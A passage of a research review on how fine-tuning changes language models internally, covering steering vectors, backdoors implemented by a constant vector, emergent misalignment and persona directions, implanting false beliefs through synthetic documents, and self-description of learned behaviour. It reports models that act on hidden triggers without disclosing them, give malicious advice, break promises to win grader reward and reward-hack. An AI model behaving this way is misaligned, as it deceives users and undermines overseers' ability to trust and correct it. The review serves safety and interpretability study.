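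This is good evidence that a vector is enough for these tasks, but weaker evidence about what the adapter learned, since two methods can produce the same behaviour in different ways. For the safe choices, the trained vector and the one extracted from LoRA had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

A simple argument suggests why gradient descent might find a shared vector. Suppose each training question pushes the vector partly in a common direction *s*, towards caution, and partly in a direction *e*ᵢ that only helps with that question:

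total push = Σᵢ(*s* + *e*ᵢ) = *ns* + Σᵢ*e*ᵢ

With 230 training questions, about 80% of the 288, the common part adds up to 230 times *s*. If the other parts are unrelated to one another, their sum is only about √230 ≈ 15 times as long as a typical one. A vector that is the same for every question would therefore mostly learn the common part. An adapter with enough capacity could also learn the other parts.

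### Reading the vector

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the extracted vectors. For a model trained to choose safely, the top ten tokens at layer 22 included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, along with the unrelated "clarinet". In the interim report, the tokens ranked lowest for a similar vector included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". Across layers 20 to 29, the share of relevant words fell roughly in step with the adapter's effect on behaviour.

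In the interim report, the ten best tokens for the extracted safety vector had small similarities, between 0.076 and 0.100. Gemma's activations have almost 4,000 dimensions and its vocabulary has about 260,000 tokens, so a random vector's best match would be expected to score roughly 0.07. The evidence therefore comes from the related meanings of the top tokens rather than the size of the similarities. The top tokens for the vector trained from scratch were mostly unrelated to safety and scored no more than 0.064.

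In the logit lens, the vector for Tokyo favoured fragments such as "teger" and "URI". The vector may still be related to Tokyo, since the logit lens has limits, but only the risk task directly supports the claim that fine-tuning pushes the model towards an existing concept.

### A general disposition or a new word

The trained vectors act at different places in the prompt. For both risk tasks, Wang and colleagues added the vector at the last token before the answer, whatever the question was about. For cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the codename:

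*m*ₜ ← *m*ₜ + *v* if token *t* belongs to "City 12345", and *m*ₜ ← *m*ₜ otherwise

Here *m*ₜ is the MLP's output at token *t*. Adding the steering vector in effect gives the codename a new meaning. When later layers process "City 12345", they receive a vector that works somewhat like the one for Tokyo, so they can use the information about Tokyo that they already encode.

The risk task and the other tasks support different conclusions. In the risk task, adding one vector changes the model's behaviour in general, and the model doesn't need to look anything up. In the other tasks, the model needs to connect a particular name with a particular concept, which is much closer to storing a fact. A ROME edit has the same form, since it adds a value when the input matches a key. In these tasks, the experimenters supply the key by choosing the tokens at which to add the vector.

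That choice is easy because each model learned only one hidden city or function. If a model had to learn two cities, a single vector could not make one codename mean Tokyo and the other London. The model would need a separate vector for each and a way of selecting between them. So the account doesn't cover the experiments in which Feng and colleagues taught a model facts about where 20 people live, or those in which Dai and colleagues taught a model thousands of biomedical and academic facts.

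The steering-vector account may still help explain why a model that learns a hidden city's identity can answer other questions about the city, while a model with an edited fact often fails to apply the fact's consequences. ROME searches for a value that makes the model output the edited answer, such as "Syria". The city task trains a vector on distances and directions to many different places, so the vector has to work as an input to later calculations. Comparing a codename trained on one kind of question with a codename trained on many kinds would test whether this variety explains the difference.

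### Training only the embeddings of new tokens

A token's meaning enters the network through its embedding, so training only that embedding can also teach a model a new word. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025). They added new tokens to the vocabulary, gave each a random embedding and trained only these embeddings on yes-or-no questions, such as whether one token is smaller than the next. They also tested equality and the subset relation, and averaged each result over ten runs.

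When the training questions contained only the minimum information, the models mostly reproduced the statistics of the training answers. For the order relation, every training statement was true. Llama correctly accepted 97% to 99% of the new statements that followed from a chain, but denied that a token was smaller than itself only 9% of the time. The embeddings apparently encoded little more than that the relation holds. Both models averaged 0.45 accuracy over all the tests, compared with 0.39 for guessing answers in proportion to their training frequencies.

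With more varied examples, including false statements, the averages rose to 0.65 for Llama and 0.60 for Mistral, compared with a baseline of 0.49. The table shows Llama's accuracy on chains in the order relation. In the second row, the model kept its original embeddings, and the prompt stated the relations between ordinary letters.

| Steps between the two tokens | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
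|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Relations in the prompt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Accuracy rose with the distance between two tokens, whereas it should have fallen if the model worked through the chain one step at a time. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the embeddings encode approximate positions, so errors matter less when two tokens are far apart. In a two-dimensional projection, the new tokens lay in order along a curve that resembled the arrangement of Llama's embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 99. Llama could then compare the tokens using the same mechanism it already uses to compare numbers.

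The published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, concludes that the core of the reasoning happens during training rather than when the model answers. The order of the tokens would then be in the embeddings before anyone asks a question, much as a grokked transformer inferred ages from comparisons during training. However, the curve was visible only after Shaki and colleagues averaged the embeddings from all ten runs. They infer the connection with numbers from the curve's shape and did not trace the circuit that compares the tokens.

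They also dispute the reversal curse, because Llama learned symmetry with an accuracy of 0.75 when trained on the minimum information. They attribute the curse to the ambiguity of the word "is". But their questions include both tokens and require only a yes or no answer, while the original failure occurs when a model has to produce the missing name. A model could pass the easier test by detecting that the two tokens have similar embeddings.

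### How a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour

A constant vector can implement a backdoor, even though the model has to behave differently when the trigger appears. Wang and colleagues trained vectors that made the model choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe option otherwise, with accuracy of about 1.0 on new questions. They added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present.

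Attention offers an explanation. The last token compares its query with the key of each earlier token to decide what to read. With *h* for the last token's activation, *W*(*q*) for the query matrix and *k*ⱼ for the key of token *j*, and leaving out the rescaling steps, the vector *v* changes the score to

score(*j*) = *W*(*q*)(*h* + *v*)·*k*ⱼ = *W*(*q*)*h*·*k*ⱼ + *W*(*q*)*v*·*k*ⱼ

The second term can be large for the trigger's key and close to zero for all the others. Suppose the trigger and ten other tokens have equal scores at first, so that each receives about 9% of the attention. If the vector adds 5 to the trigger's score, its share rises to

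*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 10) ≈ 94%

If the trigger isn't in the prompt, the vector has no matching key and barely changes what the last token attends to. If the trigger is present, the last token copies information from it. That information could happen to push the model towards risk, even though the vector itself pushes towards safety.

To check whether attention matters, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model with the last token's queries copied from the original model. The backdoor stopped working when they copied the queries in all layers. Because the vector acts only at the last token, copying the queries makes the model attend to the earlier tokens almost as it did before steering. The result supports the first half of the explanation, but it doesn't show that the information copied from the trigger points towards risk. They call their evidence preliminary.

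The model learned the backdoor but failed the out-of-context test. It was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a backdoor, whether the researchers trained it with LoRA or a steering vector. The interim report suggests that the earlier success by Betley and colleagues may have been luck or that Gemma 3 12B may be too small. Because LoRA also failed, the result doesn't show whether some kinds of out-of-context reasoning need more than a steering vector.

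### When every layer can change

Adapters in all layers achieved almost no out-of-context generalization on the hidden cities and functions. An adapter in one layer worked, probably because it had less capacity to overfit the training questions. The results are therefore limited evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes many layers. Restricting the adapter to one layer may produce both the simple vector and the generalization. On risky or safe choices, adapters in all layers did generalize, but Wang and colleagues compared the directions only for single-layer adapters.

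Different training runs also produced different vectors. When the researchers trained vectors for the same function with five random seeds, the results had low cosine similarity to one another. They were no more similar to what Wang and colleagues call the naive vector, which is the difference between a model's activations for the real concept and for its codename:

*v*(naive) = mean *h*("London") − *h*("City 12345")

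Adding the naive vector worked well in early layers, so it represents the right concept. If training only recovered the model's existing representation of London or of division by four, the trained vectors should resemble that representation.

Vectors with low cosine similarity can still have the same effect. Suppose two vectors share a useful part of length 1, and each also has an unrelated part of length 2 at right angles to everything else. Their cosine similarity is only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging vectors from several runs would preserve the useful part and shrink the rest. Shaki and colleagues did this with their embeddings, and the average accuracy hardly changed. Nobody seems to have tried it with the vectors for hidden functions. Many distinct directions may also produce the same behaviour, which is likely for the safety vectors, according to the interim report. In that case, fine-tuning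 would find one of many directions that trigger a concept.

Wang and colleagues' study, presented at an ICML workshop, used only one model. Testing whether single directions are specific to this kind of generalization would also require training the same adapters on separate facts that can't share a vector.

### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to get money quickly.

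The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

*h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Each direction *d*ᵢ has a strength *f*ᵢ, which is zero for most directions at any token. The autoencoder had 2.1 million directions. The researchers selected the 1,000 that became most active after harmful fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

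One of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less malicious. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. The researchers think GPT-4o learned such characters in pretraining. Strengthening such a character makes the incorrect training answers more probable, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour. This explanation is similar to the one for the cautious model.

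Other work in 2025 also points to a small number of directions. The OpenAI researchers report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with low-capacity adapters, down to a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can add only multiples of one vector. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models.

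The toxic persona doesn't fully explain the misalignment. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a direction related to sarcasm did increase factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed in their mixtures of bad behaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of a single direction. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code, but not after training on bad legal advice. It calls steering with one vector a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

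*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI in December 2025, examined directions that became less active after harmful fine-tuning. Several were related to giving advice and answering questions. Restoring the direction whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making the answers incoherent. Removing such directions from the original model often had only a limited effect. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the model's usual assistant character as well as strengthen a malicious one.

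These results count against an explanation with one *interpretable* direction, but not against one with a constant vector. A single vector can combine several changes, for example

*v* = 2*d*(toxic) + *d*(sarcastic) − 3*d*(assistant)

Different training data could also produce different vectors. To test the steering account, one has to split the effect of fine-tuning on each prompt *x* into a constant part and a part that varies:

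*h*(fine-tuned, *x*) − *h*(original, *x*) = *v* + ε(*x*)

The account holds if *v* alone produces most of the new behaviour. OpenAI's measurements average over prompts, so they can't show how much ε(*x*) contributes.

### Tests in 2026

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the resulting change in its activations over many prompts, and added this average to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful answers in every category they tested, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also had broad effects.

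The averaged vector seems to have kept the general change but lost some of the specific one. The steered model's harmful answers contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned model's. This would be expected if ε(*x*) holds much of the training task and *v* holds the broader disposition.

The experiment has two limitations. The researchers added the average at several times its natural size, so the experiment shows what the direction can do, but not how much it contributes after ordinary fine-tuning. Their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model can do badly on them because it no longer refuses, even if it hasn't become malicious in general. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors weakened refusals. In the same work, the effects of steering spread only a little between domains, so broad misalignment may depend on how the vector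 is constructed.

In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components that produce the direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, using LoRA on attention and MLPs. For each copy, they defined a direction at layer 23 as the average difference between its activations for misaligned and aligned answers. They then inserted the fine-tuned output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far the activation turned towards this direction.

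Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers next replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuning data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

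The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing those layers. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one copy to another recovered, on average, between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for fixed misaligned answers.

This is further evidence that different harmful datasets lead to a common internal change, but that change is not always as simple as one MLP adding a vector. When training can change attention, several heads in different layers produce part of the turn towards the direction, and their outputs can vary with the prompt. Inserting the five heads into the original model reproduced only about 22% of the turn for the medical copy, and about half for the other two. The rest must come from other components or from interactions between them.

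Haseeb and Tahir did not measure whether the heads add the same vector for every prompt. A head could do this if it always reads from the same part of the prompt's format. The replacement experiment used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also started from the same model, so the heads they share may reflect that starting point as much as anything about misalignment.

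## How descriptions in training documents connect to behaviour

Emergent misalignment comes from training on examples of bad behaviour. A model may also adopt a behaviour after training on documents that describe it without giving any examples. Conversely, a model trained only on examples can correctly describe the behaviour it has learned. The same internal concept might explain both effects, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

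### The Pangolin experiment

In the founding experiment on descriptions, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of the chatbots, but no training text showed any of the seven doing its task. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and an answer counted as correct if it fitted that chatbot's task. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, as in the Latent AI example.

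| Model | Training documents | Prompt names | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | None | Chatbot | 2% |
| GPT-3 175B | Each description repeated 300 times | Chatbot | At most 6% |
| GPT-3 175B | 300 paraphrases of each description | Chatbot | 17% |
| LLaMA 13B (best model) | Paraphrases, and documents linking companies to chatbots | Company | 9% |

Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference between 2% and 6% to noise in the automatic scoring, so only the models trained on paraphrases clearly succeeded. Examples of how three other chatbots behave didn't help unless the training data also contained paraphrases. In later work on capitals, Jang and colleagues found that their model could retrieve a fact from an unfamiliar prompt only after it had seen similar facts in varied forms, which may explain why paraphrases were necessary.

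Each score is an average over seven tasks, so 17% could mean that a model performs one task almost every time and the others hardly ever. Models usually fail to combine facts from separate documents. With one wording of the company prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, even though no document mentioned both the company and the language.

Models were better at recalling a description than at acting on it. With enough data, even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task in response to new prompts, but they improved less at performing it.

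A description can also affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens replies that earn a high reward. The prompt asked in English for a film review, and the reward was

*R* = sentiment + 10 · *g*

where sentiment is between 0 and 1, and *g* is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. A copy that had not seen the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the bonus for German. A copy that had seen them replied in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. Afterwards it tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Reinforcement had apparently turned a trait linked to one name into a general habit.

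### Three steps from a description to an action

To answer a question about the weather as Pangolin, a model needs a mechanism with three steps:

1. **Binding.** Training has to link the name "Pangolin" to answering in German.
2. **Recall.** The name has to retrieve this trait when the prompt doesn't mention it.
3. **Action.** The retrieved trait has to make the model write German.

Factual recall doesn't need the last step, in which the model acts on what it has recalled. When "John Doe lives in" leads to "Tokyo", the model only has to output the stored fact, but when "Pangolin" leads to "German", it has to write a German sentence about the weather rather than the word "German".

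The small models that recalled descriptions without following them had completed the first step, but it is less clear which later step failed. A question about the weather may not have triggered retrieval of the trait, or the models may have retrieved it but been unable to use it.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports the reverse test, in which models that had learned the descriptions saw examples of a chatbot's behaviour in the prompt and had to name the chatbot. They mostly failed, except GPT-4o with the chatbot Pangolin. They were better at describing the behaviour. This fits a one-way link from name to trait, like the one behind the reversal curse.

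The assistant can take on a character's traits without sharing its name. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories that gave a certain type of character, such as a helper, an unusual trait. The names and scenarios varied, yet the assistant took on the traits of characters it resembled. The format of the text also seems to matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on raw human-written documents didn't cause emergent misalignment, while instructions and responses generated from the same content did, at rates of up to 10.42% in Gemma 3. One interpretation is that the instruction-and-response format attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls persona binding. These results describe behaviour and don't show where in the network the link is.

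### Does the model represent the description as true?

Researchers now often implant claims with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written articles, textbooks and other documents that all assume a claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The trained models used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. As with Pangolin, varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single text.

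To see how the model represented these claims, they trained a linear probe on its activations for true and false statements about other subjects. They counted a claim as implanted if the probe classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Most claims passed, except the most absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The same claims also passed when a system prompt asserted them, even though prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. The probe therefore can't show how firmly a model holds a claim.

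A stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B used 20 false and 20 true claims that the researchers had implanted, and 20 others that they had not. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 claims to separate true from false, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, missing only the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model may not disbelieve a claim just because a probe can distinguish it from true ones, since the probe's output also depended on how ordinary a statement seemed.

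A more basic limit for the Pangolin question is that these probes are run on statements that already contain the claim, so they can't show whether the model can recall it from a name alone. They also concern facts about the world, whereas Pangolin's description is about how the model should act in a role. At best, the probes measure a result of binding, and they don't test recall or action.

### Tracing documents to behaviour

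Two experiments from 2026 varied only the training documents, which shows that the descriptions cause the difference in behaviour. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on matched documents about why people use AI assistants. In one version, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. The models then played a game in which they could send part of $10 to another player, who received triple that amount and could return some of it.

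After seeing ten exchanges in which another person had returned little, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent that person an average of $0.08, while the copy trained on documents about helpful users sent $4.30. The first copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record determined the return, so its documents had changed how it treated people rather than just making it less willing to send money. With no record of past exchanges, both copies sent more than the original model, so the effect isn't just general distrust.

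Kumar and colleagues also looked inside the models. They fitted a truth direction on the original Qwen, using statements about cities and translations, and found that each copy represented its own documents' claims as more true than the competing claims. They then tried to change the behaviour by steering other directions:

- Steering along a direction built from personas and traits changed the amounts sent by at most $0.09.
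- Moderate steering along a direction for negative emotions changed them by at most $0.13, though stronger steering had more effect.

These negative results are useful because they make a simple change of persona or mood an unlikely explanation. But Kumar and colleagues used the truth direction only to read the models' claims, so it remains unclear whether the representation it detects drives the choices. The two copies also made different choices despite similar predictions. When the other player was an AI user with a generous record, both predicted a return of roughly $15 on $10, but one sent $3.70 and the other about $8.60.

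How strongly a description affects behaviour also depends on the model's earlier training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of an OpenAI o3 checkpoint documents with opposite claims about what an automatic grader rewards. The test asked the model to complete a coding task that required breaking an explicit promise:

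| Checkpoint | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards completion | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The documents had a much larger effect on the late checkpoint, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened the step from a belief about the grader to an action. But this checkpoint often discussed the choice in its written reasoning. In those cases, part of the step happened in text, and Berglund and colleagues' definition of out-of-context reasoning would exclude it.

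A model can also state an implanted belief but respond to later training in the opposite way from what was intended. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents meant to stop reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) from leading to broader misalignment. The model described reward hacking in positive terms, even when challenged. But when they later trained it on examples of reward hacking, it became more broadly misaligned than the base model did after the same training.

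### How a represented trait could become German

The best evidence on the last step comes from *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), which used examples to fine-tune three small open models to reply in German to every prompt. As a transformer writes, it stores the attention keys and values of every earlier token and uses them to access information from the prompt. When the original model answered a prompt using the keys and values stored by the fine-tuned model, it mostly replied in German. Giving the fine-tuned model the original model's keys and values mostly removed the behaviour.

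So the original weights can produce German if the prompt's stored internal states carry the right information. Much of this effect came from a few positions that were the same in every training example, such as the fixed tokens of the chat format. That makes sense for a behaviour that applies to every prompt, but a trait specific to Pangolin should depend on the name. The result may also depend on light training, since models relied less on the stored states after full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates.

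The same method could test the Pangolin mechanism. Researchers would train a model on descriptions, give it a question addressed to Pangolin, and transfer only the keys and values at the name into the original model. If the original model then replied in German, those keys and values would contain the retrieved trait, and the original weights could act on it. If the transfer worked only when it included keys and values from later tokens, recall would probably happen after the name. None of the studies above includes this test, so they provide no direct evidence of where recall happens or how a trait learned from a description becomes an action.

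### From behaviour to self-description

Betley and colleagues studied the reverse direction, from behaviour to description, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as risky choices or insecure code, without including self-descriptions in the training data. They then prompted the models to describe themselves. One model generated "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

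Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small a change could produce such answers. They used risky choices, insecure code and a game in which the model tries to make a person say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
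|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rank LoRA in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The main text gives the high rank as 32 and the appendix as 64. A single direction unsurprisingly captures the effect of a rank-1 adapter, which can add only multiples of one vector. A fixed amount of this direction worked almost as well, which is more informative because it means the adapter hardly needed to adjust the amount to the input.

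These scores have limits. Bozoukov and colleagues chose the best layer for each task after seeing the results, and they didn't report how the original models answered. They also scored only the self-descriptions, without checking whether a steered model still made risky choices or wrote insecure code. Wang and colleagues had checked behaviour as well, but only for risk, where one vector could produce both the choices and the self-description.

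A correct answer may also have little to do with the model itself. If a vector strengthens the concept of risk, the model may answer "risk" when asked which option it prefers, but it might give the same answer about a stranger. Asking the steered model about other people would help show whether its answer is specific to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a similar control on unsteered models. The models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about capable AI agents in general. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour at least as accurately as its own did.

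### Is self-awareness specific to a domain?

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own representation of self-awareness. They compared vectors for risky choices and insecure code in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B and found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. These low similarities are weak evidence for separate representations, because Wang and colleagues also found low similarity between vectors from separate training runs on the same hidden function.

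They also removed the part of each risk vector that lay along an insecure-code vector. The share of correct self-descriptions stayed at 0.92 or higher. But removing a part with cosine similarity *c* leaves a vector of relative length

√(1 − *c*²)

which is 0.96 even for the largest similarity, −0.27. The vector hardly changed, so the test could barely have failed.

Moving the vectors between tasks is a better test. Risk vectors produced correct descriptions of insecure code in only 18% to 22% of answers, and code vectors produced correct descriptions of risky choices in 10% or 11%. The vectors therefore carry different traits. The model could still use the same circuits to describe any trait, just as it can use the same circuits to name many different cities.

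### When behaviour comes before self-description

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined a case that one constant vector can't cover. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, and the value of a product with scaled attributes *x*ᵢ was

*U* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

with five weights *p*ᵢ for attributes such as price and noise. The model saw only the right choices. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked it to imagine being the character and state the weights. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between these stated weights and the weights they inferred from its choices.

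| Training steps | Correlation of choices with true preferences | Faithfulness of self-description |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to make good choices long before it could describe them. When the researchers removed the adapter one layer at a time, they found that the later checkpoint's choices and reports depended on layers five or six positions lower than the earlier checkpoint's did. In a 14B model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 produced much more faithful descriptions than training all of them. This resembles Feng and colleagues' layer-freezing result for where people live.

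Atkinson and colleagues also estimated how much each adapter weight contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 pairs of adapters, the cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 for faithful adapters and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. When they switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task, faithful adapters needed one-eighth to one-twelfth as many matrices as unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect on the other task. This is causal evidence that choosing and reporting share weights. But they built every faithful adapter on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the earlier, so other differences between the checkpoints may contribute to these results.

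### Could one direction explain both?

The simplest shared explanation is that the model represents each trait with one direction. Training on documents about Pangolin would link the direction for German to its name, and training on examples of German replies would add the same direction in more contexts. Later layers could then use it both to write German and to describe the habit. The risk vectors support part of this explanation, because they produce both a behaviour and its description. They provide no evidence about documents, because all the training data consisted of choices.

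Models can also describe a behaviour without performing it, or perform it without being able to describe it. Small models recalled Pangolin's task but didn't perform it, while Qwen after 1,000 training steps made good choices that it couldn't describe. In Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the model responded to the trigger but failed to report it. These cases rule out the strongest version of the account, in which any representation of the trait is enough for both abilities, but both could still depend on a shared direction that has to be strong enough and appear in the right layers.

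A direct test would train one copy of a model on descriptions of Pangolin and another on Pangolin's German replies, without descriptions. Researchers would measure how each kind of training changed the average activation at the name:

*v*(documents) = mean *h*(documents) − mean *h*(original)

*v*(examples) = mean *h*(examples) − mean *h*(original)

They would then add each vector to the original model at the name, trying several layers and strengths. If the vectors share a direction, adding either one should make the model answer in German as Pangolin and also say that Pangolin answers in German. Removing the shared direction should also weaken both abilities in both copies more than removing a random direction does.

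The account would be wrong if, at every layer where the vectors had any effect, the vector from documents produced only the description and the vector from examples produced only the behaviour. It would also be wrong if removing the common direction left both abilities intact in either copy. As with the vectors for hidden functions, a low cosine similarity between the two vectors wouldn't be enough to refute a shared effect.
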